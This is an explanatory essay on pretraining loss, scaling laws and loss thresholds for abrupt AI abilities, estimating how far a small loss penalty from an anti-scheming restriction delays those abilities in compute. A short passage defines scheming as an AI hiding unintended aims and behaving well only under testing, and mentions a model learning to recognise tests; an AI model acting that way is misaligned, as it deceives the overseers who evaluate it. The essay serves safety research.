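# Pretraining-loss thresholds for abrupt AI abilities, and how far a small loss penalty delays them

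## Pretraining loss, training compute and abilities that appear abruptly

Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. It falls predictably as developers use more computing power for training, and models with lower loss tend to do better on most other tasks too. On some tests, however, scores stayed at the level of guessing across many model sizes and then rose steeply. One explanation is that a model lacks the ability being tested until its loss falls below a threshold. If so, anything that raises loss slightly, including a restriction adopted for safety, could delay an ability until the developer uses far more compute. Whether this explanation is right and how long the delay would be are separate questions, and the evidence for each is different.

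### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the base model on examples and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earned a reward.

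Loss is the score for those predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gives "really" a probability of 0.01 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like" (these numbers are invented). The negative natural logarithms of the three probabilities are 4.61, 1.61 and 3.91. Their average, 3.38, is the loss on this sentence, in units called nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. If more training doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, its negative logarithm would fall by 0.69 and the average by 0.23.

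Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 29, so the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 29 tokens. Researchers also call the loss "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity". Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, uses the terms interchangeably in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposes the measure as a common yardstick for AI developers. The post gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5.

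The differences in that record look tiny. In a DoNews report on OpenAI's perplexity data, Yang Liang (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that solved long-open problems in mathematics. So the model behind the first ChatGPT and its much stronger successor differ by about 0.08 nats. These figures come from one fixed collection of OpenAI's own code and shouldn't be compared with losses from elsewhere. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score changes with the dataset and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

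### What more compute buys

Within one family of models, loss follows a simple curve. The usual formula, a scaling law, is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

C is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). L(C) is the loss that a run of that size reaches. E is the irreducible loss, the average loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a writer's next word could be either "chocolate" or "cheese". The other term, A·C^(−γ), is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. The coefficient A sets its size at a given compute, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

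The formula assumes that the developer spends the compute well. A fixed budget can go to a bigger model or to more text, and the Chinchilla scaling law, which takes its name from a DeepMind model of 2022, covers both:

L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. Compute, C, is roughly 6·N·D. For a given compute budget, the best model size is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of training tokens is proportional to C^(α/(α+β)), as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) sets out. With these values, both reducible terms in the formula shrink in proportion to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β).

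Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that α and β are both one third for current language models, whatever the details of their data and architecture. That makes γ one sixth. The claim comes from a position paper and is still a hypothesis, but it agrees reasonably well with the Chinchilla models. Liu and Gore's fit to those models gives A = 1710 and E = 1.76, which yield the following losses.

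| Training compute (FLOPs) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.37 | 2.13 | |
| 10^23 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 0.12 |
| 10^24 | 0.17 | 1.93 | 0.08 |
| 10^25 | 0.12 | 1.88 | 0.05 |
| 10^26 | 0.08 | 1.84 | 0.04 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it but lowers the loss by less, because every tenfold increase removes the same fraction, about a third, of the reducible loss that remains. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^6, or 64, times the compute. Equal reductions in loss therefore require rapidly growing increases in compute. Starting from 10^24 FLOPs, the first reduction of 0.05 nats requires multiplying compute by 8, the next by a further 24, and the third by a further 1,500 or so.

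These constants are approximate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data behind one of the original Chinchilla estimates and found that the published formula did not fit it. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants biased the predictions further. The error bars were also far too narrow. Getting error bars that narrow would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500. Correcting these errors did not change the general shape of the curve.

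The law also describes a fixed training method, but developers keep improving theirs. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss in OpenAI's record fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The record runs by date, and over the years a developer both spends more and finds better methods, so the faster fall doesn't refute the idea that progress in loss gets harder. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOPs, which would test the law. According to Liu and Gore, a better architecture or better data lowers A but doesn't change γ, so the whole curve shifts down while further progress along it remains as slow as before.

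### Emergence, as researchers first defined it

Although loss curves are smooth, scores on particular tasks often jump, and in 2022 the obvious way to describe these jumps was by model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, the line stays flat at the level of guessing and then rises sharply.

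One example is arithmetic. The test covered addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers, and each prompt included a couple of worked examples. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at about 2·10^22 FLOPs and 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at about 10^23 FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

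That gap between the two families is a problem for defining these abilities by model size. If three-digit addition needs a model of a certain scale, that scale should not differ fivefold between two similar kinds of model. Wei and colleagues knew this and gave a clearer example. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near it. PaLM had also used less training compute. Size was therefore a proxy for something else, perhaps better data or changes in architecture, but nobody had run the experiments that would separate those explanations.

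Loss was a natural candidate because it reflects better data and longer training as well as model size. Wei and colleagues tried it briefly, plotting scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against perplexity on Wikipedia text. The graph looked much like the one against compute, which was to be expected because perplexity and compute were closely correlated in the models they had. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) went further in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They redefined emergence in terms of loss because, in their experiments, certain abilities appeared only when loss fell below a particular value.

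Researchers still most often define emergent abilities by model size, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's (2025) survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The survey also describes the field's central dispute, which is whether the jumps are real or a product of how researchers score the tests.

### Why a developer would need to know

An AI system is scheming if it pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them, for instance by behaving well only while they are testing it. A developer might try to make scheming less likely by changing pretraining, such as by leaving out documents that explain how companies test and monitor AI models, or by choosing an architecture that gives the model less room for reasoning nobody can read. These restrictions usually make the model slightly worse at predicting text, because it has less data or a less efficient design.

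The developer cannot afford to train its largest model twice to measure the effect of the restriction. So it trains pairs of small models, one with the restriction and one without, and compares them. Suppose the restricted models have a 1% higher loss. On the tests that small models can do at all, the scores barely differ.

A 1% rise in loss barely changes a model's predictions. If loss rises from 2.00 to 2.02, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token falls by about 2%, for example from 0.135 to 0.133, which no user would notice. But 1% is a larger share of the progress between OpenAI's models. For GPT-4 it is 0.009 nats, about a ninth of the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured for 2022 to early 2026, OpenAI needed about five months to gain that much, and at the later pace it needed three weeks.

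Abilities that the small models lack pose a harder problem. The restricted and unrestricted models both score at chance, so comparing them is uninformative. Failure at one scale is also weak evidence of failure at the next. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at about 5·10^23 FLOPs. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but PaLM, with the same general design, later beat chance at 2.5·10^24 FLOPs.

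Loss is the only number that still differs between the two small models. It also has practical advantages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning and that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But this forecast of general strength does not cover particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

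A developer that overestimates the delay may reject a protection against scheming that has only a small drawback. If it underestimates the delay, it may adopt the restriction, find its models well behind a competitor's on some valuable task, and hurriedly drop the restriction. For a dangerous ability, a delay might be welcome. The argument for expecting a long delay is as follows.

1. An ability depends on loss alone. Two models with equal loss are equally good at the task, whatever their size, data or training method.
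2. The ability stays absent until loss falls below a threshold, η (eta). Du and colleagues offer experimental support for this premise and for the first.
3. The restriction raises loss by an amount δ (delta) at each level of compute. Tests on small models can establish this only for small models; the premise extends it to large ones.
4. Loss falls slowly as compute grows. This follows from the scaling law, so long as the training method stays the same.

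When the unrestricted model reaches η, the restricted model is still at η + δ and needs further training to close the gap. The ability therefore appears later in the restricted model, perhaps by a large factor in compute. On the Chinchilla figures above, a 1% penalty at 10^26 FLOPs is 0.018 nats, nearly half the loss reduction from the last tenfold increase in compute.

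## The claim that an ability appears once loss falls below a threshold

The delay argument assumes that an ability depends on loss alone and that it stays absent until loss falls to η. The evidence for both premises comes mainly from one set of experiments, in which Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University pretrained more than 30 models from scratch and compared the models' losses with their scores on 12 tests.

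Two models with the same pretraining loss, L, could do quite differently on an exam. A model's score depends on its loss on the exam's answers, whereas L is an average over all the training text, and exam answers make up very little of that. Du and colleagues observed that loss varies from one document to another. If the training text contains nothing like the question, the model has to generalize, and how well it does so can depend on things other than its loss, such as its size.

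### Twelve tasks and three long runs

Du and colleagues used the same training text, tokenizer and architecture for every model they trained. The text was four parts English to one part Chinese, and most of the English came from web pages. For the main experiment they trained three models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. The two smaller models trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and tested it on six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese.

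| Kind of task | English test | Chinese test | Score as loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Rose from the start |
| Picking the likeliest continuation of a scene | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Rose from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Rose from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Rose from the start |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until about 2.2, then rose |
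| Math word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At chance until about 2.2, then rose |

When the researchers plotted scores against loss, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve. A small model late in training and a large model early in training scored equally well if their losses were equal. The checkpoints did not fall on one curve when scores were plotted against compute, so loss predicted scores better than compute did.

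On eight of the tasks, scores rose from the beginning as loss fell. On TriviaQA the relationship was nearly a straight line, with a correlation of −0.994 between score and loss (−1 would be perfect). On the other four tasks, scores were flat at first. MMLU accuracy stayed around 25%, which is chance on four-option questions, until loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to difficulty. On RACE, where scores rose from the start, each question comes with an article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to already know law, history or computer science. The test format does not seem to be the reason, because RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with graded measures, and the bend at 2.2 remained.

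### How firmly the experiment locates the threshold

Besides the three long runs, Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run goes on, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not yet had the small final adjustments. Each of the 28 models avoided this problem by completing its own schedule. On the eight easier tasks, their results again fell largely on a single curve, regardless of model size or training length.

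On the exams and the math problems, all 28 small runs stayed close to chance. That fits a threshold at a loss of 2.2 if none of them got that low, but models that never acquire an ability cannot show where it begins, so the evidence for the onset comes entirely from the three long runs. A minimum amount of compute would explain the small runs' failure just as well as a loss threshold. By the 6·N·D estimate, none of them used more than about 9·10^21 FLOPs, while even the smallest of the long runs ended at 2.7·10^22. The reason to prefer loss is that the three long-run models, despite their very different sizes, all rose above chance at about the same loss.

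Du and colleagues were surprised that four such different tests had the same threshold, but the tests cover only two kinds of task. GSM8K-Chinese is a machine translation of GSM8K that people proofread, and C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU.

The more serious limit is that the threshold is given only as "about 2.2". A 1% loss penalty at a loss of 2.20 is 0.022 nats, and the delay argument is about differences of that size. A threshold given to one decimal place cannot show that a model at 2.22 lacks an ability that a model at 2.20 has.

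Du and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in other developers' models. They read losses and scores off the published graphs for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. On six tests of factual questions and common sense, most points again lay on one curve. The exception was LLaMA-65B, which scored worse than smaller models with the same loss while its loss was above 1.8. These points cover only the first 10% of its training tokens, and Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed its graphs in a way that distorts the early part, but they had no checkpoints to check this. Their results for Pythia, another family of open models, agreed with the main finding. The LLaMA tests included no exams or math problems, so they support the shared curve but provide no evidence about the threshold.

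### The definition and the model size it implies

From these results Du and colleagues derive a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. In symbols, with the score rescaled so that guessing earns 0,

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f is some function that increases as loss falls.

The definition also explains why earlier researchers saw abilities appear at a certain model size. If every model in a family trains on the same number of tokens, loss depends on the number of parameters, N, roughly as

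L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

N₀ and α are fitted constants, and L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that amount of text. To get loss down to η, the second term must shrink to η − L∞. Solving for N gives the smallest model that can score above chance:

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This minimum size depends on the training data, because more or better text lowers L∞. Liu and Gore propose that α is one third. In that case, if one developer's L∞ is 0.2 nats below the threshold η and that of another developer with poorer data is only 0.1 nats below it, the second needs a model 2^3, or 8, times as large. If L∞ is above η, no model is large enough. A difference in training data could be why LaMDA had to be so much larger than GPT-3 to learn arithmetic.

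The definition gives no way to calculate η for a new task, so finding it requires training models on both sides of the threshold and testing them on the task. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may not reveal any further thresholds.

### A kink or a jump

The formula allows two shapes. If f starts from zero at η, the graph has a kink, where a flat score begins to climb. If f starts well above zero, the graph has a jump, and a model just past the threshold is already good at the task. Du and colleagues saw a kink, reporting that performance "gradually climbs" below 2.2, although the word "threshold" suggests a jump.

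A restricted model needs the same compute to reach the onset whether the score then climbs gradually or jumps, but a jump leaves it further behind in the meantime. Suppose that a restriction raises loss by 0.02 nats, and that the score on some test climbs by one percentage point for every 0.01 nats below η (both numbers are invented). When the unrestricted model is 0.05 nats below the threshold, it scores 5 points above chance and the restricted model scores 3, a difference that would matter little. Now suppose instead that the score jumps by 40 points at η. The restricted model then trails by 40 points from when the unrestricted model crosses the threshold until it crosses too, which may take much more compute.

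A developer who worries about a missing ability usually assumes that its score jumps at the threshold. If the curve has a kink instead, the score only starts to rise there, so reaching the threshold is worth very little. The developer should then ask how much compute the restricted model needs to reach a useful score.

A kink is also harder to locate. A model that guesses will typically score within 0.4 points of 25% on the version of MMLU that Du and colleagues used, which has 14,042 questions, but only within about 1.2 points on their version of C-Eval, which has 1,346. At the invented slope above, a model's loss would have to fall more than 0.02 nats below the threshold, which is as much as the whole penalty, before its C-Eval score was clearly better than guessing.

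### What the delay argument needs

"Ability depends on loss" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

The claim can mean that, among models that share their data and design, those with lower loss score higher on tests. Du and colleagues have good evidence for this, and the correlation also holds loosely for commercial models. Raschka stresses that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success on tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it tracks how good the models seem in practice.

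The claim can also mean that scores on some tasks stay flat until loss falls to the threshold η. The three long runs support this reading on four tests.

The claim can also mean that loss alone determines whether a model has the ability, so any change that lowers loss to η brings the ability and any change that raises loss above η removes it. This reading is much stronger than the other two and, taken literally, is false. Suppose a developer switches to a tokenizer that splits the same text into 2% fewer tokens, and the model still assigns the same probability to the text as a whole. The average loss per token rises by about 2%, but the model is no worse at anything.

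The delay argument depends on some version of the strong claim, because a restriction raises loss in a different way than a shortage of compute does. In their experiment, Du and colleagues varied model size and training length but not the text, tokenizer or architecture, which a restriction would typically change.

To see what hangs on this, write η_r for the loss at which restricted models gain the ability. When the unrestricted model reaches η, the restricted model is at η + δ, and the loss that it still has to remove is

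η + δ − η_r

If the strong claim holds, η_r equals η and the remaining gap is δ, as assumed in the delay argument. If η_r equals η + δ, the gap is zero and the ability arrives at the same compute in both models, even though the restricted model has a higher loss. If η_r is below η, the gap is larger than δ and the delay is longer than one would expect from the loss penalty.

All three cases are plausible. Suppose a developer removes documents that explain how companies test AI models. The restricted model will be worse at predicting text about AI testing, which raises its average loss. There is no obvious reason for it to be worse at math word problems, so for those η_r would be about η + δ and the delay would be close to zero. But to recognize a test, the model would have to work out from other sources what the removed text would have taught it. That might require a much lower average loss,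 or might never happen. A restriction on architecture that limits how many steps of reasoning a model can carry out internally might hurt multi-step math far more than it hurts the average prediction.

Du and colleagues acknowledge most of this, listing architecture and training algorithms as factors they did not study. LLaMA and Pythia differ only slightly in design from their own models, and the paper leaves out networks that send each token through only some of their parameters, as well as alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models. To make losses from different training texts comparable, they suggest testing all models on one public set of text and adjusting for the tokenizer's vocabulary. This would put the losses on one scale but would not make η_r equal to η. To compare the two thresholds, someone would still have to train a restricted and an unrestricted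 family of models past the onset.

They add that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can improve its scores on tasks outside the fine-tuning data, including MMLU and GSM8K. Scores on tests that showed a threshold can therefore improve without a lower pretraining loss.

### Two thresholds inside one task

A single task can also have more than one onset. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to predict sequences of points instead of words. Each sequence follows its own fixed rule, a rotation or reflection in five dimensions that maps each point to the next. After seeing six points, a perfect predictor could work out the rule and make no further errors.

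The researchers cut several sequences into segments and mixed the segments, so that a sequence would break off and resume later. A label at the start of each segment identified its sequence. They reassigned the labels at random in every training example, so the model could not memorize them and had to work out from the context which label belonged to which sequence.

When a sequence resumes, the model has to use the label to predict the first point, because nothing else indicates which sequence is coming. It can predict the second point without the label, by inferring which of the earlier sequences the first point continues.

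The models learned to predict the second point before they learned to use the label. In most of the model sizes that Daniels and colleagues trained, the earlier skill emerged at a loss just above 0.1 and the later one at about 0.065. These losses are average squared distances between predicted and actual points, so they can't be compared with losses in nats. A person would probably find the label easier to use, and the order surprised the researchers. When they stripped the model down to the connections that each skill needed, they found two completely distinct circuits.

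They then tested a real language model, OLMo, on translation with examples in the prompt, using checkpoints that its developers publish from throughout training. OLMo could continue a translation correctly before it could start one, so it got the second token of the answer right earlier in training than the first.

The agreement across sizes is evidence that loss matters more than size, at least in this toy setting. It does not support the strong claim, because models of every size trained on the same kind of data by the same method. The experiment also suggests that a single task can have more than one threshold. A test that gives credit only for complete answers would detect only the later onset, so at a loss of 0.08 the model would appear to have learned nothing even though it already had one of the two skills. A restriction could delay one skill without delaying the other.

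### OpenAI's list of abilities by loss

The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 look like thresholds for much more impressive abilities. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese article on Pachocki's post, lists GPT-3.5 at a loss of 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91, transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and a run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

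Cotra and Denain count 13 base models in the record, all with losses measured on the same held-out code. The abilities are mostly labels that OpenAI attached afterwards. For example, the label at a loss of 0.91 is "GPT-4", which names a model and does not identify any ability that models at 0.92 lacked. To measure a threshold, a developer has to give the same test to models on both sides of it, as Du and colleagues did with MMLU.

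Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for a real threshold. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before they suddenly began solving one after another, at a loss of about 0.76. This compares earlier and later models on roughly the same test, but it doesn't show that lower loss caused the change, because OpenAI kept changing its post-training over the same period. The ability could also have first appeared at any loss between 0.76 and that of the last model that failed.

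Post-training is a large confounder here. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the same effect for open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base versions had equal perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast over time as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If OpenAI's models behave at all similarly, the mathematical results came from a loss of 0.76 combined with 2026 post-training. A model with the same loss but 2023 post-training might well have solved nothing.

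Predicting abilities in advance would be better evidence than listing them afterwards. OpenAI has made such a prediction for loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a scaling law to models that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4 and, shortly after GPT-4's training run began, accurately predicted its final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code. As Yudkowsky remarked, nobody made similar predictions for the abilities on the list. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is not such a prediction either, because it names no ability. 虎嗅网 adds that nobody knows what the new abilities will be and that today's tests may not cover them. Almost any striking result from a model in that range would therefore count as a success for the forecast.

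The loss figures may also be unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. He also reports a worry that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In addition, the test consists only of code. If OpenAI trained its later models on more code, their loss on this set would fall faster than their loss on ordinary prose, and the graph would overstate their general improvement. It is mildly reassuring that Ivanov's estimate for open models hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web text instead of code, but he is not sure that his results carry over to closed models such as OpenAI's.

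A code-only test could mislead a developer who is considering a restriction on training data. Removing documents about how companies test AI models might barely change the loss on code, so the developer would record a penalty near zero even if the model knew much less about that subject.

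## How to convert a loss penalty into a compute delay

If the threshold is real and the restriction does not move it, both models gain the ability at the same loss, η. The extra compute the restricted model needs to get there depends on how close η is to the irreducible loss, E. When η is far above E, loss still falls quickly as compute grows, so making up for a small penalty takes little extra compute. As η gets closer to E, loss falls more slowly, and making up for the same penalty can take more compute than any developer has.

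### The delay formula

The unrestricted model reaches the threshold when E + A·C^(−γ) = η. Solving for compute gives its onset:

C₀ = (A/(η − E))^(1/γ)

In the simplest case, the restriction raises loss by the same amount, δ, at every level of compute. The restricted model's loss is then E + δ + A·C^(−γ), and it reaches η at

C_r = (A/(η − E − δ))^(1/γ)

Dividing the second by the first cancels A and leaves the delay factor:

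C_r/C₀ = ((η − E)/(η − E − δ))^(1/γ)

The delay depends on how large the penalty δ is relative to the margin, η − E, which is the reducible loss a model still has when it reaches the threshold. For small penalties, each 1% of the margin that δ takes up raises the compute needed by about 1%/γ, or 6%. If δ is as large as the margin, the restricted model never gains the ability, because its loss always stays above E + δ, which is then no lower than η.

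The conversion requires a value for γ. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data estimates α at 0.3478 and β at 0.3658, which makes γ about 0.178. The original Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give about 0.155. The table shows the compute delay from a constant penalty of 0.02 nats at several margins, with γ at 0.178 and at a more pessimistic 0.15. The onset column comes from the refit.

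| Margin, η − E (nats) | Onset without the restriction (FLOPs) | Delay factor, γ = 0.178 | Delay factor, γ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3·10^21 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.20 | 1.5·10^23 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 7·10^24 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.05 | 4·10^26 | 18 | 30 |
| 0.03 | 6·10^27 | 470 | 1,500 |
| 0.02 | 6·10^28 | Never | Never |

The choice of γ affects the delay much less than the margin does. A restriction that raises the compute needed by a third for an ability that appears at 3·10^21 FLOPs multiplies it by 18 for one that appears at 4·10^26 FLOPs. A developer who tests the restriction on small models sees only the abilities at the top of the table, where the delay is small.

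The same formula works for any score if η is the loss at which the unrestricted model reaches that score. This matters if the score climbs gradually as loss falls below the threshold, as it did on the exams that Du and colleagues used. If the threshold is 0.10 nats above E and a useful score requires a loss 0.05 nats lower, the restricted model needs 3.5 times the unrestricted model's compute to reach the threshold but 18 times to reach the useful score.

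If the restriction does move the threshold, to η_r, then η_r replaces η in the denominator.

### Uncertainty about the margin

Besiroglu and colleagues had only a published graph, so they read each run's loss from the color of its dot, which is accurate to about 0.01 nats. Their estimate of E is 1.817, with a standard error of 0.03, so the uncertainty in E alone is larger than the 0.02-nat penalty in the table.

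If an ability had a threshold of 1.90 on the Chinchilla data (an invented number), a penalty of 0.02 nats would delay it by a factor of 4.7 under the refit constants. Liu and Gore's fit to the same family of models has a lower E, 1.76, and gives 2.5. The original fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be faulty, has an E of 1.69 and gives 1.9. If the refit's E is off by one standard error and nothing else changes, the factor could be as low as 3 or as high as 14. In a real refit the exponents would shift along with E, so this range is only a rough guide.

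Better statistics would still leave the compute estimate uncertain, because different constants can fit the same training runs almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and looked for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most and least optimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread arose because the standard procedure had stopped short of the best possible fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of near-best fits and provide an algorithm that computes it.

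A different formula might narrow the range. *Skaling* (2026) combines the model-size and data terms differently, and on one large set of runs its error in extrapolating to bigger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. In one comparison, though, the Chinchilla formula did better at the far end of the extrapolation. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that differences in training setup and fitting method can change a study's conclusions, and that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

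Chinchilla's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed the advice. This is little help in estimating the delay, because the best division depends on α and β but not on E.

The refit's E of 1.82 can't meaningfully be subtracted from the threshold of about 2.2 that Du and colleagues found. They measured loss on their own mixture of English and Chinese, with their own tokenizer, and the irreducible loss of that text could be well above or below that of DeepMind's text. The resulting margin of 0.38 and delay factor of 1.35 are therefore meaningless. The matching E would have to come from a scaling law fitted to Du and colleagues' own runs, and the 28 small models they trained on the same text would be a good start. Even with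 that E, "about 2.2" is too coarse. If the margin came out at 0.10, rounding alone would leave it anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, and the delay factor anywhere from 18 to 2.2.

### Penalties that change with scale

A constant penalty makes sense when a restriction puts some information permanently out of reach, which many restrictions do not do. For example, an architecture that can read only the last thousand tokens can never use a clue that came before them, however large the model is.

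A restriction might instead make training less efficient by the same proportion at every scale. The restricted model's reducible loss is then always 1 + r times that of the unrestricted model:

L(C) = E + (1 + r)·A·C^(−γ)

Setting this equal to η, solving for compute and dividing by C₀ gives a delay factor of (1 + r)^(1/γ), which doesn't depend on η or E. If reducible loss rises by 5%, every ability, early or late, needs 1.3 times the compute. If it rises by 20%, every ability needs 2.8 times the compute, but none is out of reach. A developer can therefore calculate the delay from this kind of penalty without knowing where the threshold is.

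The restriction could also lower the exponent, so that the restricted model gets less out of each increase in compute. Suppose the two models have equal loss at some small compute C₁, after which one improves with exponent γ and the other with a smaller exponent, γ′. To reach the threshold, both must shrink the reducible loss they have at C₁ by the same ratio. If the unrestricted model manages that by multiplying its compute by C₀/C₁, the restricted model must multiply its compute by that number raised to the power γ/γ′. The delay factor is therefore

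(C₀/C₁)^(γ/γ′ − 1)

The delay, as a multiple of compute, starts at 1 and keeps growing with the compute at which the ability appears. The penalty in nats grows at first, then peaks and shrinks because both losses approach the same E. A developer who saw the gap in nats shrink at larger scales might conclude that the restriction was doing less harm, even though the delay was still growing. Liu and Gore's hypothesis that γ is the same for all current language models would rule out a penalty that changes γ.

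Small experiments are bad at telling these cases apart. Say a developer trains one restricted and one unrestricted model with 10^20 FLOPs each, and the restricted model's loss is 0.020 nats higher. On the refit constants, the unrestricted model's reducible loss at that scale is 0.74. The result is consistent with a constant penalty of 0.020 nats, with a 2.7% increase in reducible loss, and with a fall in the exponent from 0.178 to 0.172 if the two curves met at 10^18 FLOPs. The forecasts are far apart:

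| Margin, η − E (nats) | Delay if the penalty is constant | Delay if the exponent is lower | Delay if the penalty is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

A second pair of models, trained with ten times the compute, might reveal a proportional penalty but would not distinguish a constant penalty from a lower exponent. If the penalty is proportional, the gap should shrink to 0.013 nats, which the developer might be able to detect. If the penalty is constant, the gap stays at 0.020 nats. It is also 0.020 if the exponent is lower, because the two pairs lie on either side of the peak in the gap. Even at 10^22 FLOPs, the predicted gap is 0.020 nats for a constant penalty and 0.018 for a lower exponent. That difference of 0.002 nats could easily be noise, since two runs that differ only in their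 random starting point also end at slightly different losses. Separating the three cases takes a series of pairs over several orders of magnitude of compute, with repeated runs at each size.

Developers can also choose one of these cases by accident when they report the penalty as a percentage of total loss. Most of that loss is irreducible, so applying the same 1% increase to larger models assumes a nearly constant penalty, even though a percentage sounds proportional. With the refit constants, 1% of a total loss of 1.92 is 0.019 nats, and 0.018 of that is 1% of the irreducible loss, E. The constant-penalty assumption produces the longest delays in the table.

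### From compute to calendar time

A delay factor is easier to judge as a length of time. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer makes up a delay factor of 1.3 in about two months, 3.5 in about nine months and 18 in about 21 months. These times would be shorter if training methods improved and longer if spending slowed.

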